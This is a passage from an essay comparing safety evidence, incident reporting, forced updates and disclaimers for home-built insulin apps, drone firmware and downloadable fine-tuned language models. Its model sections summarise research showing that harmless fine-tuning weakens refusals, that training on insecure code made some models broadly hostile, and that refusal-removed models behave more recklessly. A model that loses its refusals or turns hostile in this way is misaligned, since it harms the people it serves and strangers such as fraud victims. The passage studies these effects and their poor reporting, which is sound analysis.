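Random assignment means the result can't be explained by careful people choosing home-built systems, but the participants were not necessarily typical. MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022) reports that they had all used a pump for at least six months, though only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had any experience of automated delivery. The design also deserves a close look because Dana Lewis, who helped to start the open-source movement, is the second author of the trial report. Still, enthusiasm would not easily explain a difference of 14 points measured by sensors.

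The trial was too small to reveal much about rare injuries. Forty-four people over 24 weeks is about 20 person-years. If the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia were 15 per 100 person-years, a group of that size would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. The trial also tested only one version of the software, AndroidAPS 2.8 with modifications, and for its first 24 weeks only one pump and one sensor. Home users have since reached version 4.0.0 on many combinations of devices. The result is good evidence for the basic algorithm but not for every later release, and those releases still depend on the volunteers.

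The other randomised trials are smaller. In *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) discuss a trial in which 20 adults used AAPS for four weeks. They found no safety concerns in it, though de Bock also led CREATE. A Chinese pilot trial, *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested an open-source system on surgical patients with diabetes other than type 1. Time in range was 76.4%, against 61.2% with an ordinary pump and sensor, but the researchers warned that the trial was underpowered for rare events such as severe hypoglycaemia.

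### The Loop cohort

The participants in Lum and colleagues' study of 558 new Loop users, mentioned earlier, were much more like the people who build these systems at home. They set up Loop themselves using the community's instructions, and the researchers gave no guidance on how to use it. The researchers texted or emailed participants every week to ask about serious events. They reviewed each report and counted it only if it described someone too impaired to treat themselves.

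Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and the time below 54 mg/dL fell slightly from an already low level. Over six months, 35 people had 51 severe hypoglycaemic events, or 18.7 per 100 person-years. Five of these events involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop, and it involved neither. They confirmed no cases of ketoacidosis, although a case counted only if the person spent at least one night in hospital.

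In the three months before enrolling in the study, participants had 247 severe events, or 181 per 100 person-years, almost ten times the later rate. Part of that drop is probably real, since software that cuts insulin when glucose is falling should prevent some severe lows. But participants reported the earlier events from memory and nobody reviewed them, while the later events counted only if researchers confirmed them. Some people may also have started using Loop because they had just had a bad few months, and the next few would probably have been better anyway. The study had no comparison group, so there is no way to separate these effects.

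The participants were also a select group. Their average HbA1c was 6.8% before they started, which is already very good, and 70% of those who gave their income lived in households with at least $100,000 a year. The researchers enrolled 799 people but excluded 241, nearly all for supplying too little data. Another 77 stopped sending Loop data during the study. Of these, 15 said they had given up Loop, and nobody knows whether the other 62 had too. If people who had trouble were less likely to keep sending data, the results look better than they should. Tidepool, which employed some of the authors, planned to use the data to seek American approval for a commercial version of Loop.

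The study is nevertheless a fair test of the Omnipod connection, which volunteers had built and tested informally. The connection was only four months old when enrolment closed in August 2019, and 90% of participants used no other pump, so most were early users. Connection and communication problems made up 27% of the issues they reported, but injuries were not widespread.

### The Vancouver clinic

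In Vancouver, clinic staff built the apps from the community's code, installed them on patients' phones and helped adjust the settings. *Open-source Artificial Pancreas Systems Are Safe and Effective When Supported In-clinic* (2024) followed 248 consecutive patients on Loop, iAPS or AAPS for 17 months. Time in range rose from 64% to 80%. Patients had three episodes of severe hypoglycaemia and none of ketoacidosis.

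The clinic chose which patients could start, then reported on them consecutively rather than picking out its successes. According to Samuel and colleagues, patients had to be comfortable with technology, have used a glucose sensor for at least three months, and be able to pay for the pumps and easily install the sensor software. In the draft, the "after" figure for time in range came from only seven days. For most patients, that was the week before a visit three weeks after installation, soon after they had been offered daily appointments to fine-tune the system.

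Samuel and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.5 severe episodes per 100 person-years by treating all 248 patients as if the clinic had followed them for the programme's full two and a half years, although many had joined much later. Using the published follow-up of 17 months gives a total of about 350 person-years and a rate closer to 0.9, which is still low.

A later poster from the same clinic, *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID* (Alqahtani, Khan and colleagues), covers 1,442 patients and 1,840 person-years up to April 2025. It reports no deaths, four episodes of ketoacidosis and 14 of severe hypoglycaemia. In adults, time in range rose from 58% to 72% after three months and was still 70% after a year. In children, it rose from 52% to 62% and stayed there. These gains are smaller than those in the first 248 patients but more believable, because they come from a larger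 group and cover a whole year.

### Why the injury rates differ so much

The least reassuring results come from *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life* (Ventura, Messias and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian study of 62 people recruited through social media who ran AAPS with an older sensor, an add-on transmitter and one of two pumps. Their HbA1c had fallen from 7.3% to 6.5%. But among the 39 with sensor data, time below 54 mg/dL averaged 1.7%, above the usual target of under 1%. Of the 50 who answered a question about ketoacidosis, 13 said they had it once or twice a year. So did 4 of 10 people in a group without automation, but that group was too small for a useful comparison.

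| Study | People on an open-source system | How the researchers learned of severe lows | Severe lows per 100 person-years | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE, Burnside and colleagues | 44 | trial monitoring | 0 | none |
| Loop cohort, Lum and colleagues | 558 | weekly messages, then review | 18.7 | none confirmed |
| Vancouver poster, Alqahtani and colleagues | 1,442 | patients' reports to the clinic | about 0.8 | 4 episodes |
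| Brazil, Ventura and colleagues | 62 | one questionnaire, from memory | about 50 | 13 of 50 people, once or twice a year |

The Brazilian rate of severe lows is about sixty times the Vancouver rate. Software can't account for a gap that large, since both groups include AAPS users. Differences in training, devices and how people were asked about lows probably account for some of it. A person who gets a message every week will mention a bad night that never comes up at a clinic visit, and a person filling in a questionnaire may count episodes that a reviewer would reject. Comparing rates between studies, as Samuel and colleagues did with their 0.5 and Loop's 18.7, is therefore not very informative. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. In the British audit, 6 of 60 people had a severe low in the year before starting and 2 of 60 had one at follow-up, but that difference could easily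 be due to chance.

Small studies can miss rare harms such as ketoacidosis. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled trials of automated insulin delivery in young people, not specifically open-source systems. There were only eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 participants in six trials, but seven were in the automated groups. The pooled risk in those groups was about 2.2 times as high, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.4. One possible reason is that pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a blocked tube leaves the wearer without insulin within hours, whatever dose the algorithm sets. A single trial would probably have recorded only one or two cases, too few to show a difference.

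Together, the studies support the claim that the open-source systems improve glucose control, and they give no sign that severe lows become more common. They provide much weaker evidence on whether a particular software fault has hurt someone. No trial compared users of a well-tested release with users of a hurried one, so the studies can't show how much of the improvement is due to the volunteers' testing.

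### What researchers know about drone firmware

There seems to be no equivalent of CREATE or the Loop cohort for ArduPilot, PX4 or Betaflight. Nobody has published a study that follows a group of owners and counts crashes or injuries per thousand flight hours. Such a study would be hard to run without a list of users. Researchers have instead studied the bugs that users and developers record publicly.

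Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, reviewed 394 bugs that the ArduPilot and PX4 developers had resolved between 2016 and 2019, and kept 215 after removing duplicates, vague reports and problems with development tools. Of these, 68% were logic errors, and 90% of the logic errors showed no symptoms in flight. Mistakes in handling a failed sensor made up 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that caused a crash.

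One of their examples shows how testing can miss such a bug. A copter is about to land when its motion sensors fail. The firmware detects the failure and starts to fly home by satellite navigation. This is the right response at normal height, but below two metres satellite navigation is too imprecise to control the climb, and the copter crashes. It could have finished landing instead. Every part of the firmware did roughly what its developers had intended, but nobody had tested a sensor failure just before landing.

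Nearly half of the sensor bugs, 47%, appeared under default settings, with no unusual wind or hardware. A simulator that switched off each sensor in turn could in principle have caught many of them before release. But an aircraft with seven sensors that the firmware reads a thousand times a second has over 100,000 possible failures every second, too many to test. Taylor and colleagues therefore concentrated on the moments when the aircraft changes flight modes. Their program found ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed by the time of publication. They wrote in 2021 that developers in practice waited for users to report such faults, though either project may have improved its simulations since.

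Misconfigurations, such as missing settings or limits that did not suit the hardware, made up 19.6% of PX4 and ArduPilot bugs in a study cited by *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024). *UAV bugs dataset and taxonomy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) collected 569 bugs from the two projects and classed 168 as specific to drones. According to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), the drone-specific bugs included limits that accepted negative numbers and mismatches between hardware and software. It also found that developers had to rely on logs, settings, and trial and error to trace such bugs.

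Automated searches keep finding more problems. *RouthSearch* (2025) looked for bad combinations of the settings that control how strongly a drone reacts to an error. Some combinations made the drone circle endlessly in ArduPilot's Brake mode, when it should have stopped, and crash in PX4's Hold mode. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) found logic flaws in the handling of stored missions. PX4 read one field in a command as both an on-off option and a heading, so turning on the option could also make the drone wait until it faced a particular direction.

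The studies show that beta flying is poor at finding faults that appear only when two unlikely things happen at once, such as a sensor failing in the last two metres of a landing. They don't give a crash rate, because a project with many recorded bugs may simply have observant users, and a rare bug may never have hurt anyone.

### What people test before they upload a model

Nobody appears to have surveyed what hobbyists check before they publish a fine-tuned model, so the best guide is what they usually report alongside the file. Most start by talking to the model. Someone who trained it to write detective stories, for example, will ask for a few and see whether they are any good. This quickly catches gross failures, such as a model that repeats itself or never stops writing, but little else, because hobbyists try the kind of request the model was made for.

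More ambitious authors run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, on subjects such as school mathematics, general knowledge or programming. A fall in the score suggests that the training has damaged something. Leaderboards rank models publicly by these scores, and for years many hobbyists aimed for a place on the one run by Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Before the leaderboard closed in 2025, it ranked thousands of models on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. None of the six checked whether a model still refused dangerous requests, so an author could climb the ranking with a model that had stopped refusing them.

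People who deliberately remove a model's refusals usually test whether the removal worked by counting the requests it still declines. They also check that it answers ordinary questions as well as before. Model authors seem much less likely to test whether a model gives worse advice to someone in distress, agrees more readily with false beliefs, or behaves differently when it can use tools and act on its own. Some of these have no standard test to download, and testing for them doesn't improve a model's place in any ranking. Comma.ai, by contrast, expects openpilot forks to pass its safety tests.

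### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues, whose work Fafuła cites in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), measured how far harmless training data can weaken refusals. They trained chat models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. In one test, the share of harmful requests that a Llama 2 model complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%.

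A likely explanation is that nearly every example in such a collection shows the model doing as the user asks. Training on them adjusts the weights towards compliance and does nothing to preserve the refusals. Mixing in some examples of refusals can help, but only an author who knows about the problem will think to do it.

The damage can also spread from a narrow subject to unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Because the training data was itself harmful, the result is weaker evidence about models trained on harmless data such as recipes. It still shows that testing a model only on the subject of its training can miss the worst effects.

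### What else changes when someone removes refusals

People often describe refusal removal as a precise operation that leaves the rest of the model alone. Fafuła tested this in July 2026 with two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a version of each that the same outside developer had altered to stop refusing. All four models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The test covered 18 weeks of market data and repeated each prediction five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

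Share prices have nothing to do with refusals, and the original models never declined the task. Each altered model also received the same information as its original. If the operation had affected only refusals, the two should have made nearly the same predictions.

The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market does not explain it. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen.

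Ordinary checks would have missed most of the difference. All four models always produced a valid answer in the required format, and the two Qwen models were nearly identical on the other measures of following instructions. None of the four predicted share prices with any real skill, so scoring their predictions would not have separated them either. Fafuła found the difference only by having the original models and asking them the same questions thousands of times.

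The optimism result is the most reliable, because Fafuła had registered that prediction before collecting the data. A second registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. The finding about words of doubt is only exploratory, because the word list that defined them was not ready in time. The study is a draft by one independent researcher and used a single task in Polish and altered models from a single developer, so it can't show that refusal removal makes models reckless in general. A bias towards rising share prices also doesn't directly injure anyone, although the same bias would matter more in a model helping someone decide whether chest pain could wait until morning.

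Fafuła also ran into a problem that a drone developer would recognise. The altered Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, the small file that arranges instructions and messages in the form a model expects. This garbled the instructions at the start of each conversation. Fafuła noticed only after comparing the exact length of the processed text for the two models, then discarded the run and repeated it with the right template. An earlier pilot had gone wrong because someone had compressed the two models differently, and its main finding did not hold up. A hobbyist who downloaded the same files would have had a slightly worse model without knowing why.

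### Why the author of a model hears nothing

Someone with a faulty insulin app knows which app it is, has a log of what it did and wants it fixed. A drone owner whose aircraft crashes has a flight log and a forum to post it on. The author of a fine-tuned model usually has none of this, because the model runs on other people's computers, often offline, and the author receives no record of its conversations.

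The person who is harmed often can't report it either. A fraud victim sees a convincing letter and can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. The fraudster knows but won't complain, because the model did what they wanted. A user who gets bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad. If they do, they will probably blame AI in general, since nearly all models make mistakes and one wrong answer doesn't show that a particular model is faulty. Even a user who wants to report a problem may write to the wrong person, because someone else may have compressed the copy they downloaded or combined it with another model.

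A company that serves a model from its own computers can search the conversations for signs of trouble, but someone who releases a downloadable model sees only a download count and some comments, mostly about how well it writes and how much memory it needs. A model that has accidentally lost its tendency to refuse may get better reviews because it turns down fewer requests.

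## Warnings, incident reports and forced updates

A good log can help a developer find a fault quickly, but everyone else still has the faulty version. The insulin and drone projects have no list of their users, so they can't write to each of them as a manufacturer would. They depend on newsletters, forums and in-app messages. AAPS also limits what an outdated version can do.

### The Trio fault and iOS 26.1

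Loop and Trio run on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple updates it several times a year, and an update can break an app whose code has not changed. Loop and Learn, a volunteer group that supports users of both apps, tests the updates and announces when people can install them.

The group's advice did not always get through. In September 2025, Loop and Learn (2025) listed several problems with the new iOS 26. One affected Loop users' ability to give a bolus, the larger single dose taken with a meal. Loop's developers released a fix on 23 September, but other faults remained, so the volunteers kept telling people to stay on the older iOS. Many updated anyway, some without first installing the fixed version of Loop. On 15 October, under the heading "Don't Lose Your Bolus Button", Loop and Learn complained that "lots of people aren't getting the message".

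Some Trio users installed iOS 26.1 early, as a beta or as the near-final version that Apple calls a release candidate, and found a bug in Trio that seemed to appear only on that system. Apple released iOS 26.1 to the public on 3 November. The next day, Loop and Learn told Trio users in capital letters not to install it, but did not describe the bug. It also begged readers never to put a beta of iOS on the phone that runs their loop, although the volunteers knew about the bug so early only because some people had done so.

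The fault was probably minor. The release notes for Trio 0.7.0 contain only one fix that mentions iOS 26.1, for a "LoopStatusView Detent Issue". A detent is a height at which a panel stops when it slides up from the bottom of the screen, and this panel shows the loop's status. So the bug affected the display, and nothing in the entry suggests that Trio calculated a wrong dose. Neither the newsletter nor the release notes link the warning to this fix, but no other entry fits. A change with a slightly lower number is dated 18 October, so the developers had probably started the fix while iOS 26.1 was still in beta.

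By 27 November, 23 days after the warning, draft documentation for Trio (2025) listed iOS 26.1 as tested and gave Trio 0.6.0.9 as the minimum version for iOS 26. Version 0.6.0.9 was part of a public beta series, and the rewritten app did not have a stable release until April 2026.

Apple's settings made the warning harder to follow. Installing iOS 26.1 switched automatic updates on, so people who had turned them off had to do it again. Returning to an earlier version is difficult and sometimes impossible, according to Loop and Learn's *Version Updates*. But staying on an old system is also risky, because updates close security holes. By 23 January 2026, Loop and Learn (2026) was urging people to install iOS 26.2 soon, to do so while awake, and to check afterwards that the loop was working.

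### A rise in pump faults

A few careful users can spot a broken button, but a slight increase in pump failures since last month is harder to notice because any one person sees only a few failures.

In January 2026, the same newsletter reported that German and then American users were having trouble with a type of Omnipod DASH pod. The volunteers suspected weak batteries in one production lot. They published the lot number and told anyone travelling with those pods to pack even more spares than usual and a way to inject insulin.

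By May the volunteers had better evidence. Loop and Learn (2026) tracked pod faults over six months using data that Loop users had chosen to share. The fault rate per user per month rose from about 4% in November to about 18.5% in April. The increase was similar across versions of iOS and of Loop, so a particular software update was unlikely to be the cause. The volunteers concluded that the pods were at fault and asked users to report every failure to Insulet, the manufacturer.

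That conclusion goes a little too far, because the same article mentions that AAPS users, whose phones run Android, had seen no similar increase. If the pods alone were to blame, Android users wearing them should have had more faults too. Newer pods may react badly to something that all the iPhone apps do when communicating with them, which would explain both observations. Comparing versions of Loop would not reveal this if every version did it.

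### ArduPilot's advice to wait

ArduPilot's announcement *Rover-4.6.0 released!*, which covers planes and copters as well as rovers, opens with a warning about a problem in the release. The problem affects two lidars, the LD06 and LD19, which sweep a laser in a full circle to measure the distance to obstacles. Changes to the driver, the code that reads the sensor, had made it more sensitive to noise from sunlight. The developers advised anyone with these lidars to wait for version 4.6.1, which they expected to filter the noise better.

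The likely cause appears much further down, in a list of several hundred changes. The driver used to average its readings over slices of 12 degrees and now uses slices of 2 degrees. Narrow slices show more precisely where an obstacle is, but each contains fewer readings, so a false reading changes the average more. Suppose a wall is 10 metres away, and sunlight produces a single false reading of 1 metre. With 18 readings in a wide slice, the average is (17 × 10 + 1) ÷ 18 = 9.5 metres. With 3 readings in a narrow slice, the average is (2 × 10 + 1) ÷ 3 = 7 metres. A vehicle set to avoid obstacles could brake or swerve for something that isn't there.

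Holding back version 4.6.0 because of its known fault would have delayed a fix for a bug that could crash the flight controller on some slower boards, even though most owners don't have either lidar. The warning included instructions for the affected people, and the announcement explained how to return to version 4.5.7 if anything else went wrong. However, someone who installed the update through Mission Planner and never visited the forum could easily have missed the warning.

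### AAPS versions that expire

AAPS does not rely only on announcements to get people to update. Its developers added a new version checker in April 2019, and by that October outdated copies lost functions in two steps. According to older release notes, users had 60 days to update after a new version came out. After that, the app fell back to low-glucose suspension, and after another 30 days it switched to open loop. The developers explained that they were still getting bug reports from very old versions and that new ones contained important safety fixes.

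Since version 3.3.2.0, from March 2025, AAPS has had a simpler rule with a single expiry date. The app reminds the user once a week while at least 28 days remain, then every three days, then daily for the last two weeks. It sends the reminders after noon so they don't wake anyone at night. Once the date passes, the app switches to low-glucose suspension. It does not expire while the phone is offline, so someone in a remote place will not suddenly lose their closed loop.

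The documentation is inconsistent about what happens at expiry. The entry for version 3.3.2.0 lists low-glucose suspension, but the introduction to the same release notes still lists open loop. The difference matters if a user's glucose starts to fall during sleep, because low-glucose suspension stops the background insulin, while open loop only displays a suggestion that the sleeping user won't read. The entry is probably right, since it is more detailed and describes the newer rule, but users should not have to work that out from a safety document.

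Either way, the user can still dose by hand after expiry. The main danger is that they don't notice the change and let their glucose stay high for hours. That can be serious, but it usually develops more slowly than an overdose. A Loop app built in a browser can fail more abruptly, because Apple's system for distributing test apps stops each build from opening after 90 days. Loop's automatic build process is supposed to make a fresh copy every month, but in January 2026 the volunteers reported that GitHub had disabled it for most users. They didn't understand why, and asked people to start the build themselves.

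Forced updates also move people onto code that may have new faults. Version 3.4.2.0 of AAPS, from April 2026, corrected the calculation of carbohydrates still being absorbed, a fix the developers said covered a "dangerous edge case". Three smaller releases followed, fixing problems with pairing one pump, activating another and several other things. Users who waited a few weeks to update could have avoided these problems. The long notice period is therefore useful in itself, because it lets the keenest users update first.

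The rule also has an exception for old phones. Recent versions of AAPS need Android 12, and the developers did not want to cut off people who couldn't afford a new phone or had another reason to keep their old one. For these users they published updates that change only the version check. Someone with Android 9 can therefore keep using version 3.2.0.4, from February 2024, but without later improvements.

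### The 2019 overdose

In May 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued its first warning about home-built insulin systems. It had received a report that one patient needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. The FDA said the patient had combined an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorised automated dosing system.

The agency did not know exactly what had gone wrong. In its statement, which AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas* quotes at length, it mentioned products that use their own algorithm to convert the raw signal from an authorised sensor to a glucose value. The FDA had evaluated neither that algorithm nor the dosing software, and it warned that the glucose values could be wrong. The overdose could have come from a false reading, as in the earlier worked example, from an error in the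 dosing software, or from a problem that arose only when the two were used together.

OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS replied jointly on Twitter that the incident had happened outside the United States and that the patient had recovered. They did not dispute the report, and asked users to report adverse events on home-built systems "if and when they occur". This was the right response from people who could reasonably have feared a crackdown. But users running the same combination could learn only that it had once gone badly wrong, because neither the FDA nor the developers identified the reading, setting or line of code responsible.

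The FDA also invited patients and doctors to report problems to MedWatch, its public reporting programme. These reports do not automatically reach the volunteers who could fix the code, while a problem posted in a Facebook group may reach those volunteers but not necessarily the FDA.

### How manufacturers issue corrections

Approved insulin apps have dangerous faults too. In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. 9to5Mac's *t:connect iOS app for insulin pump could kill users, says FDA* reports that the app could repeatedly crash and restart. Each restart opened a new Bluetooth connection, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than expected and stop delivering insulin. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. It had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. Version 2.7.1 fixed the fault.

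In 2025, Insulet's Omnipod 5 iPhone app could enter a digit twice if someone held down a number field to magnify it and pressed the digit at the same time. A person who wanted 2 units of insulin might request 22, unless they noticed or the system's maximum dose blocked it. Insulet wrote to users and health professionals on about 11 September. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) lists 174,013 units covered by the correction and attributes the fault to software design. The public entry went online on 10 October.

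Insulet had a contact list, which Loop and Learn lacks. Insulet could push the corrected app to every device, ask each user to press a button to confirm that they had received the warning, and write again to anyone who had not confirmed. Loop and Learn can put a warning in its newsletter, but it cannot tell which Trio users have read it.

Phone updates cause trouble for approved products as well as community-built ones. Breakthrough T1D's *Warning issued for Dexcom G6 users* concerned a product that did not work properly with Android 16. Manufacturers also force updates. In version 2.7 of Dexcom's G7 app, glucose readings could stop updating, so alarms might not sound. Dexcom's *What is the iOS G7 app 2.7 Safety Notice about?* tells people on that version to update if they want to keep using the app.

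### Why the injury counts are hard to compare

The 224 injuries from Tandem's app and the single overdose in the FDA's 2019 warning don't show that home-built systems are safer. American manufacturers must record and investigate complaints, and must report serious injuries and many malfunctions to the FDA. Volunteers have no such duty, and a user who has a problem overnight may tell a friend, a doctor, a Facebook group or nobody.

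Manufacturers also record problems that hurt no one. In 2026, the maker of MiniMed Go, an app that reminds people about insulin doses, found that some alerts could fail to appear when a particular setting was off. MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) reports three complaints and no harm. Three similar complaints in an online group would probably not have appeared in any official count.

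Comparing reported injuries can be misleading when reporting rates differ. Suppose a commercial app and a home-built one each injure 1 user in 500. The commercial app has 100,000 users and injures 200, and the company hears about roughly 100 of them. The home-built app has 10,000 users and injures 20, of whom 2 post about it. Even after adjusting for the number of users, the commercial app appears five times as dangerous, although the true risk is identical. In reality, nobody knows how many people use the home-built systems or what share of injuries they report, so there is no reliable way to correct the comparison.

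The 174,013 units in the Insulet record are the number of copies the correction covered, and the record includes no count of injuries. Warnings and recalls are good evidence that a particular fault exists, and sometimes that it hurt people, but estimating how often users get hurt requires a study that follows a known group, as the Loop cohort study did.

### What model cards warn about

The natural place for a warning about an open-weight model on a hub is the model card, the description page published with it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. About 74% had a section on training that the author had filled in, but only about 17% had one on limitations. The data come from 2022, before most of today's fine-tuned chat models existed.

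Later figures are no better. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 450,000 model cards and found that 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the text was copied from a small set of other cards. This implies that only about 0.6% of all cards describe risks in text written for that model.

Copying is a particular problem for modified models, because the copied text may describe the original model without the changes. Someone who fine-tunes a chat model on recipes and accidentally weakens its refusals may publish it with the original developer's description of its safety training. Readers would then be more confident in the model's safety than if the model card had been blank.

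It is less clear whether a better card would change what people do. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. Documentation therefore seems to attract users, but these cards described the whole model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a warning. Rao and colleagues tested risk reports that a program had drafted from existing cards and records of real incidents. In the final study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals considered which model to use for a particular application, and the reports encouraged them to choose more carefully. But the participants had been asked to think about the choice, and people outside a study may download a model without reading its report. There seems to be no study of whether people stop using a model after a warning appears on its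 page.

### Where people can report a harmful model

Someone who traces a problem to a particular model on Hugging Face can open a discussion on the model's page or report the model to the company. A discussion works well for a broken chat template, if the author still reads the comments. Reports to the company are mainly for content that breaks the site's rules, so they are a poor fit for a model that gives subtly bad medical advice.

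Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions. Many entries begin with news stories, which tend to name a well-known product or just "AI" and rarely identify the exact model file. The database is useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but it would be hard to tell from it that one fine-tuned model was causing more trouble than another.

Compulsory reporting applies mainly to the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 has a similar rule for frontier developers. A hobbyist training a small correction on one graphics card falls far below the thresholds.

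Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a way to send each report to every developer it might affect, because they had noticed that the same flaw often appears in several models (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*). Their proposal would suit open-weight models well, because a weakness in an upstream model may persist in hundreds of modified versions, just as a bug in shared pump code affects both Loop and Trio. Somebody would still have to work out which versions had inherited the weakness, and many of their authors may no longer maintain them.

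Even a perfect report would not reach everyone who had already downloaded the model. AAPS can check whether it has expired because it is a program with an internet connection, whereas a weight file is only data. The program that runs the model could compare the file with a published list of faulty versions if its developers added that feature and the user left it switched on and went online. Without such a check, the author can add a warning to the model's page, but only people who return to the page will see it.

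## Disclaimers, licences and liability

Nearly every user sees the download page once, though few return to it, and most authors publish a disclaimer there. Authors can use a disclaimer to deny any warranty (a promise that the software works), make the user responsible for the consequences, warn of a danger, or support a claim that they never sold or distributed anything. Only the warning can prevent an injury. The other statements affect who pays if someone is injured, and they work much better against a user who agreed to the terms than against a stranger who didn't.

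### Four disclaimers compared

The table compares a notice from Trio's developers, ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)*, openpilot's disclaimer and the usual wording for a fine-tuned model.

| Software | Denies a warranty | Makes the user responsible | Tells the user about danger | Denies selling or distributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trio | no | yes, "at your own risk" | only that no regulator has approved it | partly: "developed by enthusiasts" |
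| ArduPilot | yes | yes, in the full licence | no | no |
| openpilot | yes | yes, and the user must cover comma.ai's losses | only that it is early test software | yes: it is "not a product" |
| Typical fine-tuned model | yes, through a standard licence | sometimes | rarely | no |

"At your own risk" doesn't explain what the risk is. A beginner could read Trio's notice without learning that a false sensor reading can cause an overdose. ArduPilot's wording is less specific still, because it comes from a standard licence shared by thousands of programs of all kinds. ArduPilot's developers also openly say they distribute their program, whereas the volunteers behind Loop avoid saying so about theirs because of medical device law.

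Comma.ai asks the most of its users, who must indemnify the company by covering its losses and lawyers' fees if their use of openpilot leads to a claim. The company also describes the program as research software, but a court might not give that label much weight when an estimated 30,000 devices are in use.

Many people who publish a fine-tuned model pick a licence from a menu, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, whose standard text disclaims warranties. Those who have removed a model's refusals often add that users are responsible for whatever they do with it. One model card from 2023 compares such a model to a knife, a gun, a lighter and a car. Users who read a notice like this learn that the refusals are gone, but it won't deter a fraudster, and the fraudster's victims will never see it.

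### When the user gets hurt

Suppose a bug in an insulin app gives an adult user an overdose. If the developers denied any warranty, the user can't easily claim that they broke a promise. The user could still argue negligence, meaning that the developers failed to take reasonable care. It is unclear whether that would work in Britain. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, point out that no court has decided whether the developers owe users a duty of care. It would also be hard to work out which of the many contributors around the world was responsible.

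The developers could argue in their defence that the user voluntarily accepted the risk, since building a closed loop is a deliberate choice. They could also argue that the user was partly to blame. If the damages were £100,000 and the court found the user 40% to blame for ignoring an alarm, the user would get £60,000. For either defence, the developers would want to show what the user knew. A record of the user's progress through the eleven AAPS objectives would probably be better evidence than a line about using the app at one's own risk.

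A disclaimer has less force when a business relies on it. British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, although this rule doesn't normally apply to unpaid volunteers. In the United States, a supplier generally can't use a contract to escape product liability for personal injury. IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* (2016) quoted the software lawyer Heather Meeker, who said a supplier could be liable for exploding light bulbs even if it gave them away on the street.

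### When a stranger gets hurt

Michael Overly, another lawyer in the IEEE Spectrum article, said that openpilot's licence and disclaimers protected the developers from claims by people who downloaded the software, but that an injured third party could still sue for negligence. The two back-seat passengers who died in the Louisiana crash described earlier did not have to accept comma.ai's terms before getting into the car.

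Overly suggested adding an indemnity, and openpilot's disclaimer now includes one. An injured stranger can still sue comma.ai, but the company can then try to recover the money from the driver, up to what the driver can pay. If a court awarded an injured pedestrian $2 million against the company and the driver could pay $100,000, the company would still lose $1.9 million.

The lawyers disagreed about whether openpilot is a product. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared code to published instructions, which the American constitution protects as speech even when the activity they describe is dangerous. Lawrence Rosen, who specialises in open-source licences, also thought it was not a product, but said developers could be at risk if they encouraged unsafe use or failed to warn people properly. Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, said he didn't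 know.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product under liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopaedia, and both needed liver transplants. The appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The claims could cover defects in the app, but not the ideas in its output. The parties later agreed to settle.

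The closest case to the openpilot crashes involves a commercial driver-assistance system. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a car on Autopilot hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing one of them. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone. Although Tesla had told its drivers to stay attentive, the jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict.

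None of these cases involved free open-source software. No court seems to have published a judgment on whether the disclaimer of openpilot, ArduPilot or a home-built insulin app is enforceable after an injury.

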